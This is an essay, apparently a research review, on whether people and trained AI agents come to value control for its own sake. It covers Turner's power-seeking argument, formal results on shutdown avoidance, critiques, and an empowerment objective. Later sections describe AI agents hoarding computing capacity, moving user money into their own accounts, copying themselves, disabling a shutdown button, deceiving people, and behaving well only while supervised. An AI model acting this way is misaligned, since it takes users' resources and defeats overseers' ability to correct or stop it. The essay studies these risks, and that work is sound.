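- Cached value: deciding for herself has usually turned out well, so she has a stored sense that it is worth having. She doesn't work out whether it will help this time.
- Inborn drive: she would want to decide even if deciding had never brought her anything.
- Side effect of learning: her brain learns more from gains that follow her own choices, so she overrates what she picks, although she places no value on picking as such.

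### How a means can become an end

Cached value relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding too. In experiments in the 1930s, chimpanzees worked for tokens that they could later exchange for food. Being in control may become rewarding in the same way if good outcomes usually follow it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest this as one origin of the preference they found, since people tend to do better in situations where they can choose.

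We can describe the process with the same kind of learning rule as before:

stored value ← stored value + α × (extra reward from control − stored value)

Suppose control has always brought one extra unit of reward, so its stored value is 1, and then it stops bringing any. If the learning rate α is 0.05, each decision removes 5% of the remaining stored value, which falls to 0.36 after 20 decisions and 0.002 after 120. Chimpanzees should likewise lose interest in tokens that no longer buy food.

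In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport claimed that a motive can outlive the purpose it first served, which he called functional autonomy. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming rich on land, and a miser who learned thrift in poverty may keep hoarding. Allport thought the past explains how such a motive began but not why it persists.

A conditioned reinforcer should lose its value when the rewards paired with it stop, whereas a functionally autonomous motive should persist. It is hard to show that a real motive has become autonomous, because an old sailor who still longs for the sea may still get excitement or company from it. Similarly, someone who once wanted control for its results may still be getting results that an observer doesn't notice.

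### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters could try to distinguish the four explanations with six tests. In the third, control counts as having no instrumental value if people do just as well without it.

| Test | Planned benefit | Cached value | Inborn drive | Side effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes fully known and fixed | no preference | preference | preference | preference fades with practice |
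| A price on control | pays up to the expected benefit | pays more than that | pays more than that | pays because own options seem better |
| Long experience of control that never pays | stops on noticing | fades, perhaps slowly | lasts | lasts while rewards are uncertain |
| Outcomes made worthless | stops at once | lasts at first | lasts | lasts at first |
| Unfamiliar setting | depends on what the person expects | only if old experience carries over | present from the start | absent until learning begins |
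| A computer that chooses equally well | indifferent | prefers to choose | prefers to choose | prefers own choices after learning |

A standard way to test whether a rat relies on cached values is to make an outcome worthless. Experimenters teach the rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it is full, and then see whether it still presses when no food comes. A rat that works out the consequences of pressing should stop at once, while one that relies on a cached value should continue for a time. In a similar test for people, experimenters would let them get used to choosing between pictures that earn money, then tell them the money no longer counts. If people still paid attention to who chooses, planned benefit couldn't explain it. If they stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, because even an inborn drive for control might concern only outcomes that matter to a person.

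Existing experiments cover parts of the table. People preferred free choice even when rewards were certain, which is evidence against the explanation that this preference is a side effect of learning. The preference for rooms with different slot machines is weaker evidence against the explanation that people plan for a later benefit, because the tokens' values could change.

Short laboratory tests can't separate a cached value from an inborn drive in adults, because adults have decades of experience in which control usually led to better outcomes. Someone who has made ten noticeable decisions a day for 20 years has made 73,000. If the cached value of control is an average over all of these, 120 decisions in which control brings nothing extra will lower it only from 1 to 0.998. A preference that lasts through such a session therefore rules out only a cached value that changes quickly. A preference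 that disappears isn't decisive either, because people may learn that control is useless in that game and still value it elsewhere.

Cached value is also hard to distinguish from a side effect of learning if the learning took place before the experiment. A person may value deciding because it really brought more reward, or because their brain exaggerated the rewards that followed their own decisions, and either history could leave the same stored value.

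In a longer experiment, researchers could raise two groups of animals. One group would get more food when the animals choose for themselves than when the experimenter chooses. The other would always get the same amount either way, and its rewards would be guaranteed so that any side effect of learning had time to fade. If adults from both groups equally liked choosing, this would be good evidence for an inborn drive.

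### Removing the instrumental part

Economists have mostly tried to rule out planned benefit. They call the right to make a decision that affects oneself or others a decision right. Its instrumental value is what the holder gains from better outcomes, and its intrinsic value is whatever the holder would pay for it beyond that.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the intrinsic part by having people value the same prospects with and without a decision attached. A "principal" could keep a decision about a project or hand it over to an "agent". Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, which set the project's chance of success. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to put in for them to hand over the decision. At that level, the principal should be indifferent between the two options.

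For example, suppose a principal has a 60% chance of earning £20 if they keep the decision, and would delegate it only if the agent's effort gave at least a 75% chance of £20. Later, the experimenter offers the principal both prospects as plain lotteries and asks what sum of money is worth as much as each one. If the answers are £11 and £14, the principal was willing to give up £3 in value to keep the decision.

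The lotteries carry the same risks as the decisions, so a dislike of risk can't explain the gap. They also have the same consequences for the agent, so generosity and envy can't explain it either. Bartling and colleagues concluded that people value decision rights intrinsically. According to Neri and Rommeswinkel, who built on this work, the value was higher when more was at stake and when the principal's and agent's interests were better aligned. The second result is surprising because a principal risks less by delegating to an agent who wants the same thing.

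The comparison controls for the benefits that a decision right brings within the experiment, but not for the value that a principal may have learned to place on decision rights over years of work and family life. Cached value and an inborn drive therefore both remain possible explanations.

### Betting on oneself

Owens and colleagues removed the instrumental value of control by asking people what they believed. In a 2012 working version of their study, participants looked at quiz questions for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance that they, or an anonymous partner, would answer correctly. They then chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if they got a certain question right and a bet that paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. The screen showed their earlier estimates but not the questions. Since both bets paid either $20 or nothing, anyone who cared only about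 money should have picked the one with the higher estimated chance.

Participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, while their stated beliefs justified doing so in 56.3%. This 3.6-point gap is smaller than the 8.5 points in the published paper, although both versions put the premium at 8% to 15% of expected earnings. The gap was widest when keeping control meant giving up little in expected earnings. When the two chances of success were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a justified 53.8%.

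The method may underestimate the premium. To encourage honest estimates, the experimenters sometimes paid participants according to either their own answer or a random lottery, and a higher estimate made it more likely that their own answer would count. Someone who wanted control therefore had a reason to overstate their chances, which would make their later bets on themselves look justified.

Participants also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Owens and colleagues could calculate a consistent price for control for 69 participants. On their more cautious estimate, 18 would pay to bet on themselves, six would pay to avoid doing so, and 45 showed no premium in either direction. If everyone has an inborn drive for control, it is too weak in most people to show up in this task.

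People may also prefer to bet on themselves because they know less about the partner, and many people dislike unknown odds. To test this, the experimenters gave some participants information about the partner's confidence, and gave others that information plus the partner's earlier quiz score and the question's difficulty. The premium calculated from individual prices did not shrink with more information, but the overall gap between bets and beliefs almost disappeared in the group given the most information.

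### Refusing to delegate

Planning is a less plausible explanation for choices in the shape-guessing experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. Participants got no feedback in the part where they could delegate, so they couldn't learn about the shapes by guessing. They failed to delegate 47% of the time when delegating was the better option, but delegated only 5% of the time when guessing was better. Their mistakes cost them an average of about 70 pence per trial.

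The premium was at least as large when participants stood to lose money. In these trials a wrong guess cost £10, so guessing had an expected value of −£5. On average, participants were indifferent between guessing and delegating only when the algorithm would reduce the expected loss to 82 pence. They were willing to lose an extra £4.18 to make the guess themselves, or £3.53 after correcting for overconfidence, compared with £2.50 in the trials with gains, though the difference between gains and losses was not significant. Participants were no more willing to delegate when they could lose money, even though delegating might have helped them avoid regret.

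A side effect of learning can't easily explain this result. Each shape appeared only once, so participants had no earlier successes with it to make them overrate it. They could have overrated guessing in general, since half of their guesses in the first part of the experiment had succeeded. But their estimates of their own accuracy should have captured at least some of that bias, and the premium remained after the correction.

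Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the remaining value intrinsic, but two of their three suggestions about its origin are instrumental at some level. One is the history of reward already described. Another is that a brain that gets extra reward from its own successes will learn how to repeat them, whereas a person who lets others choose loses the chance to learn. The third is that people see more ambiguity in delegating than in deciding for themselves.

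Since no rule connected the shapes to the money, participants paid to make a guess that gave them no control over whether they won. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that many results of this kind come from a wish to be the author of an outcome. It cites evidence that people reject algorithms that predict far better than they do, unless they can influence the prediction slightly.

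In *Motivator and Moralizer*, Bucknoff (2021) had people play versions of a space-pilot game that differed in how much control they felt they had, then choose which to play. Players tended to choose versions that let them keep control of their actions, even when that meant giving up outcomes they wanted. Disruptions to their actions put them off more than disruptions to the results. This preference for control might persist even if it no longer brought any reward, though it too could come from a lifetime in which clumsy control led to failure.

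### Power, interference and self-reliance

A person who keeps a decision right gets several things at once. They can shape their own outcome, they may shape someone else's, and they stop another person from deciding for them. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, call these freedom, power and the absence of interference, and define all three with mutual information:

- Freedom is the information that a person's own preferences carry about their own outcome.
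- Power is the information that their preferences carry about other people's outcomes.
- Interference is the information that other people's preferences carry about their outcome.

This measure resembles empowerment, but it starts from what people want instead of what they do. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer either of two cards. If they always get the one they prefer, they have 1 bit of freedom. If someone else picks without knowing their preference, the person has none.

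Neri and Rommeswinkel tested 244 people in pairs. In each pair, one person bid for the right to pick a card, and if the bid was too low, the other person picked. Suppose the better card pays the bidder 85 points and the worse one 15. Holding the right guarantees 85 points, while leaving the pick to someone with unknown preferences gives an average of 50, so a bidder who is indifferent to risk should bid 35. After accounting for each bidder's attitude to risk, which they measured separately, Neri and Rommeswinkel found that the intrinsic value of holding the right was about 20% of the difference between the payoffs, or 14 points in this example, which would raise the bid to 49.

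To separate the motives, they varied what the right gave the bidder. In some rounds the other person earned the same from either card, so a winning bidder had no power over them. Bids were no lower in these rounds. In another version, a winning bidder received a single card that always paid the higher amount, so winning gave the bidder no choice but kept the other person from deciding. Bids were mostly higher than in the version with two cards.

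Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference. This motive best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of bidders, depending on the version of the experiment and how they measured the motives. However, freedom and interference always changed together when there were two cards, so the evidence for separating them comes from comparing the two-card bidders with the 31 who played the single-card version. The models also allowed for only one motive at a time, so they couldn't identify someone who both liked freedom and disliked interference.

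Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) reached a different conclusion in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Their experiments in France and Japan separated the desires for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance. People in both countries placed a significant intrinsic value on keeping control, which supports the earlier findings, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. Both studies found that power matters little, but they differ on whether people value control because they mind being subject to others or because they want to do things for themselves.

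Offering people a computer that chooses as well as they do could help to show whether they dislike interference from other people or want to rely on themselves. People who only dislike interference should be happy to let the computer decide, but people who want to rely on themselves should not. Participants in the shape-guessing experiment gave up money to avoid an algorithm, which fits self-reliance better, though some may have seen the algorithm as another person's indirect influence.

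The motive may also depend on what is at stake. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that the intrinsic value of decision rights varied with the size of the stake, the risk, and whether people faced gains or losses. People who cared more about self-determination valued decision rights more. When people faced losses, a preference for non-interference also contributed to that value.

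Empowerment treats another person's interference like a coin toss, since both make outcomes less responsive to the agent's actions. If people would pay to stop another person from deciding an outcome, but not to stop a coin toss from deciding it, no measure of controllability alone can explain their behaviour. A model would also need to represent who or what causes the outcomes that the agent doesn't control.

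### Intrinsic at which level?

Even if a long experiment found an inborn drive for control, one could object that the drive would still be instrumental, because evolution would have favoured it only if control helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. On this view, nothing evolution has made us want has intrinsic value, except perhaps reproduction.

This objection confuses why a motive exists with what the person wants. Sweet food was a good source of energy for our ancestors, which probably explains why people like sweetness. But someone who puts a calorie-free sweetener in their tea is not trying to get energy, and learning that it has no calories needn't make it taste less sweet. Similarly, a person could want control without wanting anything that control brought their ancestors. The simulated agent whose reward function encouraged it to open empty boxes is another example. That reward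 function did well because it helped the agent get meals, but opening boxes was itself rewarding to the agent.

The objection does show that "intrinsic" and "instrumental" are too vague on their own. Philosophers disagree even about whether instrumental value is a kind of value. In *Instrumental value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002) contrasts writers who think a useful object has a value of its own with those who think it merely leads to something valuable. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that if instrumental value is a kind of value, it must be a kind of extrinsic final value. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and that value is extrinsic if it depends on the thing's relation to something else. A common example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which people may treasure for its own sake but only because of its history.

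Control could have value of this kind for a person. They might want it for its own sake, and want it only because of what it has brought them. Asking whether they value it "for itself" then has no single answer. It is more useful to ask which rewards the value depends on:

| Explanation | Rewards expected from this decision | Rewards from earlier decisions | Ancestors' survival and reproduction |
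|---|---|---|---|
| Planned benefit | yes | only as evidence | indirectly |
| Cached value | no | yes | indirectly |
| Inborn drive | no | no | probably |
| Side effect of learning | only through overrated options | yes, in exaggerated form | indirectly |

"Indirectly" means that evolution shaped the ability to plan or learn, but not a taste for control in particular.

If "intrinsic" means only that people pay more for control than they expect it to earn them, cached value and an inborn drive both qualify. If it also means that the value doesn't come from past rewards, cached value doesn't qualify. The economic experiments support the claim that control has intrinsic value in the first sense, but they can't support it in the second, because none of them measured or changed what participants had already learned about control.

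Whether a person values something intrinsically can also depend on the period considered. Allport's sailor values the sea for the wages at 20, but values it for its own sake at 60 if the longing would persist whatever the wages. A claim about intrinsic value should therefore specify the period it covers, as well as whether it concerns a person's present motives, their learning or their evolution. The claim that adults will give up money to make a guess themselves, even when they expect to gain nothing else from guessing, concerns present motives over an hour in a laboratory. The claim that people want control regardless of whether it has ever benefited them covers a whole life, and would require evidence from people or animals with very different histories.

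People can also value control on reflection, without being drawn to it themselves. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, and most judged freedom by rules based on the number of options. Spectators don't get the pleasure of choosing, so that pleasure can't directly explain their answers. But they may have thought that more options would be useful to people whose tastes they didn't know.

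The levels lead to different predictions if circumstances change. Suppose expert advisers came to make better choices than people could make for themselves in every part of life, and everyone knew it. People who had made their own decisions only for the expected benefits would soon let the advisers decide. Those with a cached taste for control might keep deciding for themselves for years, but their children, who had never gained anything by doing so, would have little reason to develop that taste. If the children insisted on deciding anyway, an inborn drive would be the more likely explanation.

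## Whether trained AI agents would come to value control

Whether a taste for control comes from experience is easier to study in AI agents than in people, because developers choose what agents learn from and can train the same program twice on different histories. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as writing software or managing a budget. Developers train agents by having them attempt many tasks and adjusting their neural networks so that whatever led to success becomes more likely. If success often depends on having options and resources, agents might come to favour them even when they bring no extra benefit.

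Researchers who study this question usually write about power instead of control. By power they mean roughly the ability to bring about many different outcomes, which POWER measures. They count money, computing capacity and staying switched on as forms of power.

### Reinforcing the means

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the work on POWER, argues that training could give agents a preference for power in six steps:

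1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking acts again and again.
6. The parts of the network that this strengthens will probably favour power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

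Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can or, in a more cautious version, that there is "a decent chance" that it will.

The first five steps describe how a cached value forms, with an AI in place of a person. The sixth, which is contentious, rests on the fact that developers usually reward results. An agent that gains a resource to finish a task and an agent that likes having resources take the same actions, so a reward strengthens either motive.

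A small calculation shows when training could distinguish between the two. Suppose reserving spare computing capacity raises an agent's reward by 1 on 60% of tasks and doesn't change it on the rest.

| Agent's habit | Average gain if capacity is free | Average gain if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never reserves any | 0 | 0 |
| Always reserves some | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reserves some only when it helps | 0.6 | 0.54 |

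In both columns, training strongly favours reserving capacity over never doing so. But if reserving capacity carries no penalty, agents that reserve it indiscriminately do just as well as those that reserve it only when it helps. With a penalty of 0.1, the difference is only 0.04. The sixth step is therefore more plausible if developers let agents collect resources without penalty during training. The calculation shows only that rewards would do little to prevent the indiscriminate habit, not that the habit would prevail.

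Turner describes mild and severe forms of the result. In the mild form, an agent tends to reserve a little more computing power than it needs, or moves a small share of the money it earns for a user into its own account. In the severe form, it copies itself to other computers "just in case", and may say that this will help it serve the user. Neither form requires a plan against humanity, and the agent might care about people in other respects. Turner compares this with flattery, which a model may learn if people reward answers they approve of and flattering answers win approval.

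*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a different argument, which relies more on planning. It describes systems with undesirable goals that behave well while they expect supervisors to penalise anything else, and seek power more directly once training is over. These systems want power only as a means, whereas in Turner's argument the agent comes to favour power without working out what it is for.

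### An ordinary instrumental drive?

Turner makes two predictions, which he admits are imprecise. He expects developers to find it easier to steer agents towards power than towards other goals. He also expects that agents in situations they weren't trained in will seek power in ways that don't seem to be part of a larger plan.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that both predictions already look true and that an ordinary instrumental drive explains them. An agent that serves huge numbers of people will face tasks that nobody foresaw. Acquiring spare capacity is like buying insurance, which is usually unnecessary but sometimes useful. An agent that never acquired any would be bad at almost any job. Gwern adds that every agent must at some point stop deliberating and act. A muscle could be said to "desire" to contract when it receives a signal, but the movement still serves a purpose.

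Another reader relayed Turner's reply that the preference would belong to the agent as a whole. In Turner's view, the strengthened parts of the network are not small agents with their own desires, and they would not be carrying out a step in some wider plan.

Gwern and Turner would resolve some of their disagreement by asking which rewards an agent's preference for control depends on. Both could accept that an agent acquires resources because doing so worked in training, and that it no longer works out the benefit each time. Gwern would call this habit instrumental because it is useful for getting other things, and Turner would call it intrinsic because the agent now acts on it without working out the benefit. They would still disagree about whether the habit stops when it is no longer useful.

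A developer could test whether a trained agent values control by having it sort a company's files and offering it extra computing capacity on various terms. These offers resemble the tests of whether people value control intrinsically or instrumentally.

| Offer | Agent that plans for this task | Agent with a prudent habit | Agent that wants power for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that may speed up the sorting | accepts | accepts | accepts |
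| Free capacity that can't help | indifferent | often accepts | accepts |
| Capacity that can't help, at the user's expense | declines | declines once the cost is clear | accepts if the price is low |
| Capacity that may help, but under the user's control | accepts | accepts | less keen than if it had control |

The last row is the most informative because it distinguishes power for the agent from power for the user. Turner's second prediction does not distinguish a prudent habit from a taste for power, since neither involves a larger plan. Turner's first prediction could be more useful if developers compared how easily agents are steered towards power and towards an equally common activity, such as checking their work. If the two are equally easy, power is not special in this respect.

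### Counting goals

Unlike this argument, earlier formal results on power-seeking concern how many possible goals would make it worthwhile to gain power. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

"Most" has a technical meaning here, which a game of Pac-Man illustrates. Suppose a ghost kills the player if it goes left, and the player can reach either an apple or a cherry if it goes right. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest reward in two of them, and going right is optimal in the other four. The same count works for any three different numbers, so twice as many reward functions favour survival as favour death.

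Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead to the smaller set of outcomes (here, death), rearranging them would lead to the larger set (here, survival). The settings can be rewards or anything else that influences the decision. A player that heads for the ghost regardless of its settings is not retargetable.

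A player that picks its final outcome at random also meets the condition. It has no goals, but it survives two times out of three. By this definition it tends to seek power, which shows that the theorem concerns where agents end up and not what they value.

Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better training methods are more retargetable. One well-known learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, so no change to its rewards can make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and the agent earns rewards for the items it holds at the end. The agent can get a key without leaving the first room, but has to leave to get a sword. If it stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave.

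The count also depends on whether rewards are attached to moves or to the situations they lead to. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards are attached to moves, only one in five random assignments favours climbing down. If they are attached to the situations the player can eventually reach, most assignments favour climbing down, because nearly all of those situations require the player to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their result is less worrying when agents are retargetable only over actions.

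### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't pick an agent's goals at random, and an agent may not learn to pursue the rewards it was trained on. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, an agent trained on levels that always had a coin at the end may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. Both goals fit its training, but they conflict if someone moves the coin.

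Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to places it has never seen. Training has not fixed the rewards of these places, so we can rearrange them and still have a goal compatible with the training. The agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward for a place it revisits each time it returns.

Suppose shutting down is worth 5, staying in a certain room is worth 0.2 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The room is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.2 and the room is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so the agent stays. Each room that the agent can keep returning to provides another such swap. With nine such rooms, at least nine in ten of the compatible goals that favour either shutting down or avoiding shutdown lead the agent to avoid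 it.

Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that this result needs. The agent must have learned a goal, drawn at random from those compatible with its training. It must care about the distant future and be unable to return to any situation it met in training. Rewards also can't be negative. If the agent lost between 1 and 2 points per step in each unseen situation, it would lose at least 10 points in total by continuing and at most 2 by shutting down, so every goal would favour shutdown.

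### From usefulness to pursuit

Critics accept most of the mathematics but dispute what it implies about real agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the theorems mainly support the first claim, while fears of catastrophe depend on the third.

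Thorstad also shows how easily developers could change the number of states available to an agent. Suppose they replace the shutdown option with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then retire an agent safely by offering it Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might instead see that these states are much alike and treat them as it would treat shutdown. In that case, the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The same weakness gave a room full of uniquely shaped grains of sand such a high empowerment score.

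A further objection is that rearranged goals may have no bearing on actual ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more ways to be a criminal, but neither makes Thorstad more likely to become one. Similarly, agents that learn values from reasonably good training don't acquire them at random. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers this objection by ruling out goals that conflict with training. However, it still treats the values of unseen situations as random, although an agent trained on a wide range of examples might extend what it learned to new situations.

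In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what it would choose. (The title refers to doubts about common instrumental goals, not to Liljeholm's measure.) Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two actions with different expected consequences. But with three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, while a certain outcome can be extremely good or extremely bad by the agent's lights, so the certain outcome is more often the best option. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses the least chancy of three actions about 38% of the time and the most chancy about 29%.

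Gallow also finds that random agents favour keeping their present desires and having more choices later. Empowerment measures both the reliability of results and the number of choices, so these findings give some support to the idea that control is useful for many goals. But the biases are slight, and Gallow finds none towards survival or gathering resources. For example, an agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk quickly would waste time gathering resources first.

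Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more support for the idea that agents would seek power. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the second does, and others as well. If the first position extends the agent's influence in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to get it.

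The ranking can fail when a choice involves giving up some abilities to gain others, as most real choices do. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates Tarsney's proof. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

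| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Neither position gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. This problem mostly disappears if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the general result is more predictive for such an agent than for one that has to compete with many others.

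All these results concern control as a means, even those about how agents choose and not just what would help them. The theorems support Turner's third step, that many tasks involve gaining power, but do not bear on the sixth. Tarsney comes closest to the sixth when considering agents that like or dislike power in itself, and suggests treating the two attitudes as equally likely if we know nothing about an agent. Turner's argument about reinforcement is a reason to think that training would make liking power more common than disliking it. Finding out whether it does would require studying training, not just counting possible goals.

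### Agents that hoard keys

In one experiment that Thorstad describes, a means seems to have become an end. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it began to treat collecting keys as a goal alongside opening chests. In environments with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as possible and then cut down whole forests elsewhere.

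The key collector fits Turner's fifth and sixth steps better than any theorem does. But a key is only one means of control, like the boxes that Singh's simulated agent learned to open, and an agent can hoard keys without caring about control in general. A better test would train agents with several kinds of resource and then offer them a new kind. An agent that had learned to like having options should want the new resource, but one that had learned only to like keys would ignore it.

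Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would make such mistakes, because they learn from text on nearly every subject and understand why hoarding keys would be foolish. When Thorstad suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, it rejected it as inefficient. It also refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. These answers show that the model could recognise a bad plan in a conversation, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent, since someone who can explain why hoarding is irrational may still hoard. GPT-4o also had no resources to gain, so its answers don't show whether it would give anything up to get them.

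### Learning how much control one has

Artificial agents do provide evidence about the other half of the problem, estimating control. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* gives the example of a tennis player who keeps serving faults. If the cause is too little practice, the player should train more, but if it is the wind, more training won't help. To respond sensibly to errors, an agent has to know how much its actions affect the results.

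In *Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield (2026) had people and deep neural networks learn a task in which the controllability of their actions changed. The networks could solve it only when they were designed to predict errors in their own actions. Those networks adapted in ways that closely resembled human behaviour. When networks were trained to overestimate or underestimate controllability, they developed problems that partly matched those of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits.

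The networks adapted to controllability because this earned rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether they valued control. Researchers could test this by letting trained networks choose between a controllable and an uncontrollable version of the task with equal rewards. They could also compare networks trained with and without rewards for control, as in the experiment proposed for animals.

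### How agents' circumstances differ from ours

Valuing control could help people mainly because they often don't know what they will want later. Language-model agents, as Tarsney describes, usually receive a goal in words before they start planning. An agent that has its goal can work out which options will help, so a general preference for having options is less useful to it. But the developer has to train the network before knowing what thousands of users will ask for. In this respect the developer is in a similar position to evolution, and training most strengthens habits that help with many tasks.

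The range of tasks determines what kind of habit an agent can learn. If the same resource is useful every time, the agent needs only a preference for that resource, like the slot-machine agent's preference for a machine that was always best. A general preference for control is more useful when the resource that helps is money in one task, storage in another and database access in a third. Even then, an agent that understands each task may do better by planning.

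A person's cached preference for control should eventually fade if control stops bringing any benefit. But if developers stop updating an agent's network at release, a preference stored in the network can't fade this way. The agent might still notice from its instructions or recent experience that extra control is useless, and act accordingly. Without such clues, a preference produced by a few months of training could last as long as the network remains in use.

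Agents could be more or less inclined to seek control than people are, depending on the drawbacks it has for them. Long menus tire people, and looking after several options takes time. A program may find extra options easier to handle, which would give it less reason to limit them. However, Gallow warns against assuming that acquiring resources will have few drawbacks for a highly intelligent system, because what counts as a drawback depends on the system's desires. Developers can also penalize an agent for every resource it uses. In the earlier calculation, reserving capacity only when it helps has an advantage of 0.04 when the price of capacity is 0.1, and this advantage would rise to 0.2 if the price were 0.5.

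### Giving AI the aim of preserving human power

Some researchers want to build agents that value control, provided that the control belongs to people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective for such an agent. It does not try to find out what anyone wants. For each person, it considers many possible goals and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one:

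person's power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. We can apply this to the four rooms by counting only the goals of getting food and getting water, and ignoring any delay:

| Room | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
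| Noisy | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 | 0.36 bits |
| Same | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Shuffled | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | −1 bit |

Degree-ℓ empowerment gives the same ranking when ℓ is 2. The main difference is that Heitzig and Potham base the chances on a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. An agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, whereas Heitzig and Potham's agent would stop adding options when a longer menu led to too many wrong choices. For someone who chooses fairly reliably (3 on Heitzig and Potham's scale), it would offer about 19 options.

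The agent also has to weigh one person's power against another's:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × person's power)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each, enough to choose between two goals. Their combined power is −log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If one person loses this choice and the other gains a choice among 1,024 goals, their combined power falls slightly below 0. No gain for the second person could make up for the first person's loss.

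Heitzig and Potham work out how such an agent would behave in simple situations. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case the person had made a mistake. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask once and then obey. It would also commit in advance to following certain instructions, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

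The agent would usually let people pause it, unless they were too likely to pause or destroy it, or depended heavily on its help. But it would generally disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what people could achieve. It would therefore resist destruction without valuing its survival for its own sake, which is the kind of instrumental drive Gwern describes. An observer might find it hard to tell this agent from one that wanted power for itself.

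Heitzig and Potham also concede that, while increasing people's power, the agent might increase its own by more, for example by doing research that only it could understand. It might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to cooperate less well. They are not sure that such effects are undesirable, because the agent would produce them only when they raised human power by its own measure. But if its model of the world were inaccurate or its set of possible goals badly chosen, the agent could calculate that it was empowering people when it was not. As a precaution, they have it favour higher-scoring actions without always choosing the best one. They have not yet tested the proposal in large environments with real people.

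Their analysis also assumes an agent that already has the intended objective and a good model of the world. If developers tried to instill this objective by rewarding an agent for increasing human power, Turner's argument would apply to the trained agent. It would often need computing capacity, information and access to other systems to help people with many different goals, so training would reinforce acquiring these resources as well as the help they made possible.
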